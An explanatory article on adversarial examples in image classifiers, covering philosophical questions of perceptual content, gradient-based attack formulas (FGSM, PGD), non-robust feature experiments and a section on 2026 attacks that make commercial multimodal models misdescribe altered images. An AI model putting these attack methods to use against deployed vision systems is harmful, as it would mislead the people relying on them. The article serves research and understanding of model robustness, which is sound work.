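# Non-robust features, adversarial examples and the perceptual content of image classifiers

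## Perceptual content and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "panda". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. These operations depend on numerical settings, called parameters, that are adjusted by training the network on a large collection of labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a network changes its label but people still judge the picture as before. Engineers study these pictures mainly as a security problem. Philosophers are also interested in them because they cast doubt on the natural way of saying that a network that labels a picture "dog" represents a dog, or even perceives one.

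The standard illustration of an adversarial example starts with a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, which labelled it "panda". They then moved the pixel values up or down by the same tiny amount, choosing the direction separately for each value, and the network labelled the result "gibbon". Its confidence was 57.7% in the first label and 99.3% in the second, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*. The two pictures look the same to humans. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) notes that the change was too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

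Something in the network may have represented a panda before the change and then, wrongly, a gibbon. Or the network may never have represented either animal, and only registered one pattern that goes with the word "panda" in its training pictures, then another that goes with "gibbon". In that case, if the change really did put the second pattern into the picture, the network made no mistake about what the picture contained. The labels and confidences are the same on both accounts, so choosing between them requires a view of what it means to represent a panda.

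### Content, vehicle and misrepresentation

The content of a state is what the state represents about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares it to the contents of a newspaper story, as opposed to the contents of a bucket. Content sets a state's accuracy condition, which is how the world must be for the state to be accurate. If a red fish looks blue to you, your experience would be accurate if the fish were blue. Since the fish is red, the experience misrepresents it.

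Something can mislead without misrepresenting anything. A car in the driveway may mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is home, but a parked car is neither accurate nor inaccurate. The same could be true of a classifier. The output "gibbon" will mislead anyone who relies on it, but that doesn't establish that any state of the network is inaccurate.

Some philosophers deny that even human experiences have accuracy conditions. Charles Travis holds that seeing only presents us with our surroundings, and that errors arise in what we take them to be. Most of the recent literature accepts that experiences have accuracy conditions. The argument at the end of this section assumes that human experiences have them, or something close to them, but it does not assume that networks are conscious. Beliefs and sentences also have accuracy conditions, so one can ask under what conditions a network's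 state is accurate without deciding whether that state is conscious.

A vehicle is whatever carries a content. The lines on a map are vehicles, and their content is the layout of the terrain. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing of a group of neurons; in a network, it might be a pattern of activation, the numbers that the network's units compute for a given picture. Vehicle and content are easy to confuse because machine learning researchers often use "representations" to mean the observed activations, as Duede (2023) points out in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. Someone can therefore find a unit that responds strongly to pictures of dogs and call it a dog representation without having shown what its content is. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introduction to the distinction for people who study the internals of networks, puts the open question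 well: does the model represent dogs, or just fluffy-looking things?

"Feature" is used in the same two ways. Here it means a function from an image to a number that a classifier can use, whether or not a person could name or see the feature.

A classifier's state has the content "dog" only if it is accurate when the picture shows a dog and inaccurate when it occurs in response to a picture of something else. Many philosophers regard this capacity for error as essential to representation, but it is hard to account for. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If her belief represented whatever causes it, it would mean "a cat or a small fox", and it would be true. The same reasoning would apply to any other mistake, so error would be impossible.

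*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about inferring what a network represents from its internals, discusses an image classifier that mistakes a raccoon for a cat. One speaker says we call this a mistake because we apply a standard on which only real cats count. A false sentence in an encyclopedia is likewise wrong by a standard its readers apply. To say that the network's own state has the content "cat" is to say that the standard belongs to the state and would remain even if nobody applied it. Theories of content disagree about where such a standard could come from and whether a network can have one.

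### Finding an adversarial example

Write x for a picture, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The network gives each class k a probability pₖ(x), and its verdict f(x) is the class with the highest probability. An adversarial example is a picture x + δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every value still between 0 and 1, and with people's judgement of the picture unchanged. The symbol ‖δ‖∞ (the max norm) stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that the attacker may use. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel value that an 8-bit file stores as 120 can end up anywhere between 116 and 124. Other measures of size are possible, such as the Euclidean length of δ. An attacker may also aim at a particular wrong class t. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states that version as a constrained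 minimisation: within the budget, find the picture on which the network's loss for t is lowest.

The formula does not include the condition about people's judgement, but uses the budget as a rough substitute. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) chose the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity and left better measures of that similarity to future work. For the panda, the budget was about the smallest step that an 8-bit file records. For handwritten digits, however, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which people can see but which doesn't stop them from reading the digit. The definition allows visible changes as long as they don't alter people's judgement.

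Finding δ takes the machinery of training and turns it round. The loss L is a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. The attacker holds the parameters still and adjusts the pixels to push it up. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε in that direction for every value at once:

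x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the parameters and y for the correct label. This one step produced the gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain how such small changes can have such a large effect. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, then moving each value by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. The effect is this large because every change shifts the total the same way. If the directions were random, the shifts would mostly cancel and the total would typically move by about 0.03. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

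A stronger attack repeats the step. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes a small step of size α, puts back within the budget any value that has strayed outside it, computes the gradient afresh at the new picture, and steps again:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where Π is the operation of putting values back. Such a search could in principle stall in a poor spot. To see how often it did, they took five images and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other method that relies on gradients alone would do much better, while granting that some isolated, more damaging perturbation might exist.

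Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest available attack within the budget. A better attack can lower the figure, but only changing the network or the budget can raise it. In 2017, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images of small everyday objects reached 46% against an attacker who could use its gradients, and over 64% against attackers who could not.

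Attackers without access to a network's gradients can still fool it by computing δ on a different network, because perturbations can transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues already knew of cases in which the two networks had different architectures or had learned from different training pictures. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) extended the study to large models and a large dataset, and tested whether the second network also gives the particular wrong label the attacker chose. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that different networks often agree on the same seemingly incorrect label, which is hard to explain if each has merely memorised random noise in its own training set.

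### Multimodal models in 2026

Multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in sentences, have the same weakness as classifiers. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered photographs to make commercial models describe a different scene that they had chosen. They counted an attack as successful when a language model judged the resulting description close enough to a description of the chosen scene. Across six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, the average success rate was 47.7% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 97% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash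 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Numbers like these call for two cautions. First, people may notice the changes. Both groups treat a bounded change as visually negligible, but 16/255 is four times the budget in the worked example above. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that another attack's perturbations were about as far from the originals as a two-pixel crop and resize, which is "small, but not strictly imperceptible". Second, success rates depend on what counts as success. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) ran a different kind of attack on four open models, using one perturbation for many pictures. It disturbed 66.4% of the outputs but got the attacker's intended content into fewer than 1%. Small changes that leave the scene the same for a human viewer still make current models misdescribe it, but there is less evidence that viewers would notice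 nothing at all.

### The argument from features that people cannot see

From cases like the panda one can build an argument against the natural way of talking:

1. The network's verdict depends on certain features, the ones that a small perturbation alters.
2. People cannot perceive those features.
3. The features that a state responds to fix its content.
4. Therefore the network's state lacks the content that a person's percept has.

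This argument is a reconstruction from claims that usually appear separately. The suspicion behind it comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote that classifiers with excellent test results have not learned the true concepts behind the labels and have built a "Potemkin village", which looks sound on natural pictures but turns out to be a façade on other inputs. Buckner connects this to human perception by arguing that, since adversarial attacks by definition change the machine's classification and not ours, the features involved lie outside the similarities that evolution has shaped us to notice.

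Experiments on networks bear on premise 1, because the panda case alone doesn't establish it. That case shows that the features altered by the perturbation can change the classification, but the classification may also depend on features that people can see, such as the black patches around the eyes. If it depends on both, the state would at most have a mixed content, and the conclusion would have to be weaker. So it matters how accurately a network can classify pictures using only the imperceptible features, and how accurately it can do so without them. It also matters whether those features belong to the pictures or arise in the processing, as lens flare arises in a camera.

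Experiments on people are needed to establish whether they really cannot perceive the features. The definition of an adversarial example does not guarantee that they cannot, because people may see something and rightly disregard it. Buckner cites two results that count against the premise as it stands. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures in ways that fooled people who had little time to look, and Zhou and Firestone found that people can guess, well above chance, which labels a machine will give to adversarial examples.

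Premise 3 is a claim about what content is, so no experiment alone could establish it. An obvious worry is that one person may recognise a friend by her voice and another by her walk, yet both seem to represent the same friend. In its simplest form, the premise also repeats the theory that made Joan's belief about the fox true. The altered photograph has the features that the "gibbon" state responds to, so the state would be accurate, and the network would be wrong only by our standard. Anyone who wants to say that the network misrepresented the panda needs a standard of correctness beyond what its states respond to, and given such a standard, strange features no longer automatically imply strange content.

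The conclusion may hold for some networks but not others. Robust training trains a network on images with worst-case alterations, keeping their original labels. This changes which features the network's classifications depend on, so an argument that succeeds against one network could fail against another with the same architecture.

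## Features that predict the label but do not survive small changes

The panda case shows that a tiny change can disturb a feature the network uses, but not whether that feature was useful for recognising pandas. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the disturbed features often are useful. According to the paper, ordinary photographs contain patterns that people can't make out, that predict the label on new pictures, and that a small change can reverse. Training rewards a network only for getting labels right, so ears and a tail have no advantage over any other pattern that predicts "dog" equally well. On this account, an attack changes the other patterns and leaves the ears and tail in place.

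### Usefulness with and without an attacker

The definitions assume a task with two classes, such as dogs and cats, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f turns a picture x into a number, for example a measure of how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature so that its average over the pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it seem ten times as useful. The usefulness of a feature is then

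E[y · f(x)],

where E stands for the average over pictures and their correct labels. The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign. The average is 0 for a feature that has nothing to do with the label, and 1 (the highest possible value) for a feature that equals the label on every picture. If the average is negative, reversing the feature's sign makes it useful.

Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has done the worst:

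E[min y · f(x + δ)],

where the minimum runs over all changes δ within the perturbation budget, separately for each picture. A useful feature is robust if this average is still above zero. A useful non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but a robust usefulness below zero, which means that an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. For tasks with many classes, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a similar test: a feature for one class is non-robust if, after the attack, it correlates with another class instead.

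Whether a feature is robust depends only on the set of pictures, the budget for changes and how their size is measured, so the definition does not require a non-robust feature to be invisible. "Useful" refers only to one labelling task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features did poorly when transferred to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture.

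### A worked example

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a toy distribution that can be analyzed by hand. Each input is a list of numbers. The first is a strong feature that equals the label with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. The rest are weak features. Suppose there are a hundred of these, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 times the label and standard deviation 1. Any one of them alone would classify only about 62% of inputs correctly.

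Their average predicts the label much better. Its mean is also 0.3 times the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√100, or 0.1. Zero is therefore three standard deviations from the mean, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An attacker who can shift every number by up to 0.6 against the label can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.3 times the label to −0.3 times the label, which is its mean in natural inputs from the other class. The average of the weak features is then right only 0.13% of the time. The shift is smaller than the ordinary spread of a single weak feature, so no single value would look out of place. The strong feature starts at +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 leaves it on the same side of zero, 0.4 away, and it still classifies 95% of inputs correctly.

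To compute the average's usefulness, we first rescale it to variance 1. Its variance over both classes together is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10, so its standard deviation is 0.316 and its usefulness is 0.3/0.316, or 0.95. The attack changes this to (0.3 − 0.6)/0.316, or −0.95. The strong feature already has mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the attack lowers this by 0.6 to 0.30.

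| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is therefore the more useful of the two, but it is non-robust. It would count as robust with a smaller budget, because a shift of 0.1 would only reduce its usefulness to 0.63. Its usefulness becomes negative once the budget exceeds 0.3.

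Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier on this distribution. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time and the attacker can shift each feature by at least twice the weak features' mean, a classifier with error rate e on natural inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, so one with 99% accuracy on natural inputs has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The reason is that some natural inputs look just like attacked ones. In 5% of natural inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak features are right. An attack shifts the weak features to point the wrong way, while the strong feature is still right in 95% of attacked inputs. The strong and weak features disagree in both cases, and the classifier can't distinguish between them. If it follows the weak features, it classifies these natural inputs correctly and these attacked inputs incorrectly. The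 19 is the ratio of these attacked inputs to these natural ones, 95% to 5%.

This conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the toy distribution, not from non-robust features in general. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and not robust.

### Taking non-robust features out of the training pictures

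Nobody can list the features in photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues had to separate them indirectly. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, dog and frog. They also used Restricted ImageNet, which consists of photographs from the larger ImageNet collection sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. Their main networks were ResNet-50s, a common design for image classifiers. They mostly allowed changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by about 0.009, or a little over 2/255.

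If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training pictures should produce a fairly robust network even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues filtered out these features using a network already trained to be robust. Such a network reduces a picture to a set of activations in the last layer before the output, and its output is a weighted sum of them. Ilyas and colleagues treated these activations as the features that the robust network uses.

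For each training picture, Ilyas and colleagues took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust network's last-layer activations came close to those for the original. They stored the result with the original's label. If the original was a frog and the starting picture a ship, the new picture has the frog's values for the features the robust network uses and the ship's values for any others. Because the starting picture was chosen at random, those other features have no systematic connection with the label, so learning them does not help a new network predict it. They call the resulting collection the robust, or "robustified", dataset.

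They then trained a new network on it in the ordinary way and tested the network on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training pictures and method | Natural pictures | Attacked, budget 0.25 | Attacked, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, robust training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
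| Robustified pictures, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control pictures, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network that learned from robustified pictures was trained without any attacked pictures, yet it classified nearly half of the attacked pictures correctly at the smaller budget. The control shows that rebuilding pictures does not alone make networks robust. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the pictures did not merely encode the filter's parameters. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered accuracy at the smaller budget by no more than two points before it levelled off at about 48%.

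That is still far below the 82.48% of the robust network used as the filter. Part of the loss arises because the new pictures differ from natural ones. At the smaller budget, the new network's robust accuracy was 77.33% on its own training pictures, 62.49% on unseen pictures passed through the same filter, and 48.27% on the standard test set. The method also assumes that adjusting the pixels to match the robust network's features leaves all other features unchanged, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check directly. "Robustified" is therefore best read as meaning that most of the non-robust information has been removed.

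The experiment shows that vulnerability depends on the training pictures as well as on the architecture and the training method. It also roughly estimates the accuracy a network can reach without using features that small changes reverse, at about 85% on natural CIFAR-10 pictures with this method, or 91% with robust training.

The control pictures tend to look like the random starting picture, so to a person most of their labels are wrong. A network trained on them still classified 87.68% of natural test pictures correctly. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of another photograph, the control network's accuracy dropped to 45.60%, while the network trained on robustified pictures stayed at 84.10%. They suggest that the control pictures made from noise were too unlike natural ones.

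### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

A second experiment measured how well a network can perform when only non-robust features predict the right label.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the original pictures.
2. Choose a new label for each training picture.
3. Alter the picture within the budget, using projected gradient descent, so that the trained network gives it the new label.
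4. Store the altered picture with the new label.
5. Train a new network on the stored pictures, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

An image of a dog altered towards "frog" is labelled "frog" in the new training set, although a person still sees a dog and would consider the label wrong. Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of this training set. In the random version, the new label is equally likely to be any of the classes. In the deterministic version, it is always the next class on a fixed list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog "frog".

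| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, deterministic labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, random guessing would score 10%. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because its classes are very unequal in size. Of its 203 ImageNet categories, 118 are dog breeds, so if every category contributes equally, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. However, neither set of altered labels favours that answer.

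The result would be very surprising if attacks only exploited quirks of the particular network. In their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) describe a network that puts a large weight, perhaps through overfitting, on a pattern that doesn't help classify natural pictures. An attacker could fool that network by adding the pattern. But a new network trained on the altered pictures would learn to use the pattern and do badly on natural pictures. Since the new networks did well on natural pictures, the alterations must have contained something that predicts their labels.

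### Why the deterministic labels are the harder test

In the random version, the classifier could partly be learning from robust features. A robust feature starts with no correlation with the randomly chosen label, but the attack may push it slightly towards that label, and a slight correlation may be enough to learn from. In the toy distribution, suppose the attacker shifts every number by 0.6 towards a random new label. The expected product of the strong feature and the new label rises from 0 to 0.6. A classifier trained on these inputs would learn the correct use of the strong feature, even though the attack never reversed it. The effect is smaller in photographs, but *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using only robust features from the random version.

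The deterministic version closes off this route. The toy distribution has only two classes, so the new label is always the opposite of the old one. The shift changes the strong feature's usefulness for predicting the new label from −0.90 to −0.30, and that of the weak features' average from −0.95 to 0.95. A classifier trained on the shifted inputs learns to treat the average as evidence for the new label and the strong feature as evidence against it. On natural inputs, the average then leads to the right answer and the strong feature to the wrong one.

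Every picture labelled "frog" in the deterministic set has the robust features of a dog. A network that learned only from those features would classify every dog in the test set as a frog, and its accuracy would be close to zero. Correct answers have to come from other features that outweigh this misleading evidence, so 43.7% is a more impressive result than 63.3%.

Training on deterministic labels also addresses a loophole in the definition of non-robust features. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. But an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part and leave the robust part tied to the old class. A network trained on the deterministic labels would therefore learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class.

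To check which features the network had learned to use, Ilyas and colleagues tested it against both the correct labels and shifted labels, under which "frog" is the right answer for a dog. The network agreed with the correct labels on 43.7% of test pictures and with the shifted labels on 16.2%, so the misleading robust features had some influence, but less than the non-robust features.

They then remade the deterministic set using a robust network to compute the alterations. A robust network's predictions mostly stay the same under changes within the budget, so these alterations should contain few predictive non-robust features. This reversed the result, with a new network's predictions matching the correct labels on only 5.8% of test pictures and the shifted labels on 65.5%. The new network had learned to recognise the objects but assign them the shifted labels. This is good evidence that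 the earlier 43.7% came from what the attack on the ordinary network had added to the pictures.

With random labels and a robust network, accuracy was 25.2%. Ilyas and colleagues regard this as poor, and it is low compared with 63.3%. But it is also well above chance, as one would expect if small changes to an image can carry some robust information about the new label.

Two details make the deterministic result more credible. The accuracies come from the end of training rather than the best checkpoint, because choosing the best checkpoint would have required correctly labelled images. The result also does not depend on a single much-used test set. On CIFAR-10.1, which was collected separately, networks trained on deterministic labels reached 44% accuracy and those trained on random labels reached 55%.

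### Why an attack on one network works on another

If non-robust features are properties of the photographs, different networks should tend to learn the same ones, and an attack that reverses them to fool one network should also fool others. Tsipras and colleagues point out that ordinary training on any sample from the toy distribution produces a classifier that uses the weak features, so shifting those features against the label fools every such classifier.

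Ilyas and colleagues tested a more specific prediction on CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet-50 to construct the deterministic training set, then trained five architectures on it: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. An architecture that learns well from this set must be good at learning the features that the original ResNet-50 uses. It should therefore learn many of those features when trained on ordinary pictures, and attacks on the ResNet-50 should often fool it.

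The architectures' test accuracies ranged from about 25% to 50%, and attacks transferred to ordinarily trained versions of the same architectures at rates from about 60% to 100%. Attacks transferred more often to the architectures with higher accuracy. The same pattern appeared when an attack counted as successful only if the second network gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen. This would explain why networks often agree on the same wrong label, since any network that has learned useful features of frogs should label an image "frog" when a perturbation adds those features.

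The result is a correlation across only five architectures. Architectures that resemble a ResNet-50 could share both its ways of processing a picture and its sensitivity to the data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two measures of distance

The experiments leave open why a change that is small to us should be large to a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues studied this in a model where each class is a cloud of points with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The two clouds have the same shape, which the covariance matrix Σ describes, and they sit on opposite sides of the origin, with centres μ and −μ. Once a classifier has learned μ and Σ, it labels a point x by the sign of

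xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ.

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives a large weight to any direction in which the points vary little. This makes sense for classification, because a small difference between the classes is informative if the points within each class hardly differ in that direction.

In a simple example, each input consists of two numbers. The first has mean 2 or −2, depending on the class, and standard deviation 2. The second has mean 0.2 or −0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The class centres are much further apart in the first number, but the second separates the classes better. Used alone, the second gives 97.7% accuracy and the first gives 84.1%. The classifier that uses both multiplies the first by 2/2² = 0.5 and the second by 0.2/0.1² = 20, and its accuracy is 98.7%.

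An attacker limited to a change of Euclidean length 0.3 will use almost all of it on the second number. At the centre of the positive class, the classifier's total is 0.5 × 2 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, and the attack lowers it by about 6, enough to change the predicted label. The same change to the first number would lower the total by only 0.15. The attack moves the point very little in Euclidean distance, but by three standard deviations of the data, which is the distance that matters for the classifier. Over all inputs, accuracy falls from 98.7% to 33%.

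One of their theorems makes the mismatch exact. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker pays a penalty C for the size of the change. The damage is the increase in the loss, which here measures how badly the learned clouds fit the points, and not the share of points the classifier gets wrong. For a cloud with variance σᵢ in direction i, the theorem implies that the damage is the sum over all directions of

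(Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1))² − 1.

For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when the cloud is equally wide in every direction, because distance in the data is then proportional to Euclidean distance. With C = 2 and a total variance of 2 split evenly over two directions, the damage is 6. If the variances are instead 1.4 and 0.6, the damage is about 36, nearly all of it from the narrower direction.

In this model, robust training fits the correct centres but a rounder cloud than the true one. It therefore gives less weight to directions in which the true cloud is narrow, even though they help classify natural inputs. In the two-number example, moderate rounding (λ = 10 in the paper's formula) reduces the weight on the second number from 20 to about 1.5. Accuracy on natural inputs drops from 98.7% to 90%, while accuracy under attack with the same budget rises from 33% to 79%.

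Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a human phenomenon because people choose how to measure the size of a change. The data contain a highly predictive direction, and a change along it counts as small only by a standard from outside the data. They prove this for a model with Gaussian data, but photographs may not behave the same way. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that with simple Gaussian classes, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, whereas nothing similar holds for CIFAR-10.

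### What ordinary training relies on

As of 2019, the deterministic experiment was strong evidence that useful non-robust features exist in standard photograph datasets. They can also be enough for a network to classify new pictures well above chance when no other features point to the right label. Both claims can be true even if some adversarial examples do not work by reversing such features. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

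An ordinarily trained network does not necessarily rely on non-robust features alone. In ordinary training the robust features also predict the label, and a network that uses both kinds does better than one that ignores either. This holds even in the toy distribution, where the weak features together are enough to classify almost every example. The best possible classifier there still uses the strong feature when the weak ones are nearly balanced, which cuts its error rate from 0.13% to about 0.05%. An attack that shifts every feature by 0.6 still makes it misclassify nearly every time. So a network's prediction can change when only the non-robust features have changed, even though its predictions on natural pictures depend partly on features that people can see.

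Both experiments train new networks on altered pictures, so they measure what a network can learn from one kind of feature when the other is missing or misleading. They don't show how much a given network relies on each kind. The network that classified the panda as a gibbon had learned from ordinary photographs, where both kinds were present and predicted the same label. The first premise of the argument from imperceptible features, that the verdict depends on what a small perturbation alters, is therefore plausible only if it means that the verdict depends partly on what the perturbation alters.

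## Whether non-robust features lie in the data, the model or the processing

In the deterministic experiment, a network trained on altered pictures whose labels looked wrong to people learned to classify ordinary photographs. This is good evidence that some attacks add patterns that predict the label on new pictures. It doesn't show that all attacks do so, or that the patterns belong to the photographs the way a dog's ears do. An attack might instead exploit a bug, an accident of how one particular network turned out. Or a pattern might be useful, and many networks might share it, but only because they process pictures in a similar way.

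### Attacks that add nothing useful

The online journal Distill published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues together. In one of them, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which another network can learn almost nothing. An ordinary attack that makes a network call a dog an airplane might turn the picture slightly blue, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. Blue is then a useful feature that the attack has added. To keep such features out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design on the same pictures, each from different random starting parameters. His attack looks for the picture x within the budget that minimises

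L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, y is the correct class and the fᵢ are the ten other networks. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second holds the other networks to the correct one. If extra blue would move all eleven networks towards "airplane", the second term penalises it. The attack is left with changes that move f alone.

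Nakkiran tried this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and checked whether the altered pictures also fooled a newly trained network outside the ten. He then repeated the deterministic experiment with both kinds of attack.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered pictures: agreement with correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
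| After training on the altered pictures: agreement with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images scored far below chance when measured against the correct labels. It had learned to recognise the visible objects and give each one the next label on the list, as one would expect if the alterations contained nothing worth learning. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the comparison and also found that accuracy on the correct labels fell, from 33.4% with an ordinary attack to 7.8% with Nakkiran's.

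Engstrom and colleagues (the same team as Ilyas and colleagues) accept the result in their reply. They claim that fixing bugs will not remove the vulnerability as long as networks also use fragile features that help them classify. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them. They add that the new pictures fit their account of transfer, since other networks also learned nothing from the pictures that failed to fool them. This seems right, and the two positions are compatible. But the figures for the ordinary attack support Ilyas and colleagues less than their own figures did. In their deterministic experiment, the new network agreed with the correct labels far more often than with the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's version with the 8/255 budget, it agreed more often with the shifted labels. How far non-robust features outweigh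 visible ones therefore depends on details such as the budget and the network.

Nakkiran also designed a task in which only bugs can explain adversarial examples. Each picture is a square that is all black (pixel values near −1) or all white (near +1), apart from a little random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that adds up the pixels and checks the sign withstands a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares. The network was robust after one pass through the training pictures, but by the time it fitted 99.9% of them, including nearly all the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its output on almost every test picture. His explanation is that the network must label a few white squares "black" and nearly identical squares "white", which requires its output to change very abruptly over tiny distances.

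### How often ordinary attacks exploit bugs

Nakkiran searched for bugs on purpose. To find out how often an ordinary attack relies on them, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* introduces a measure that compares the attacked network with four further copies, trained in the same way from different random starts. The measure uses the average of the four copies' output probabilities:

JSΔ is the distance between the average outputs for the original and the altered picture, divided by the typical distance for two natural pictures from the same two classes.

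The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value of 1 means the copies respond to the alteration as they would to replacing the picture with a natural picture of the other class. A value near 0 means the copies hardly respond, so the attack has exploited a bug specific to the attacked network. The results for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

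| Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks with JSΔ below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

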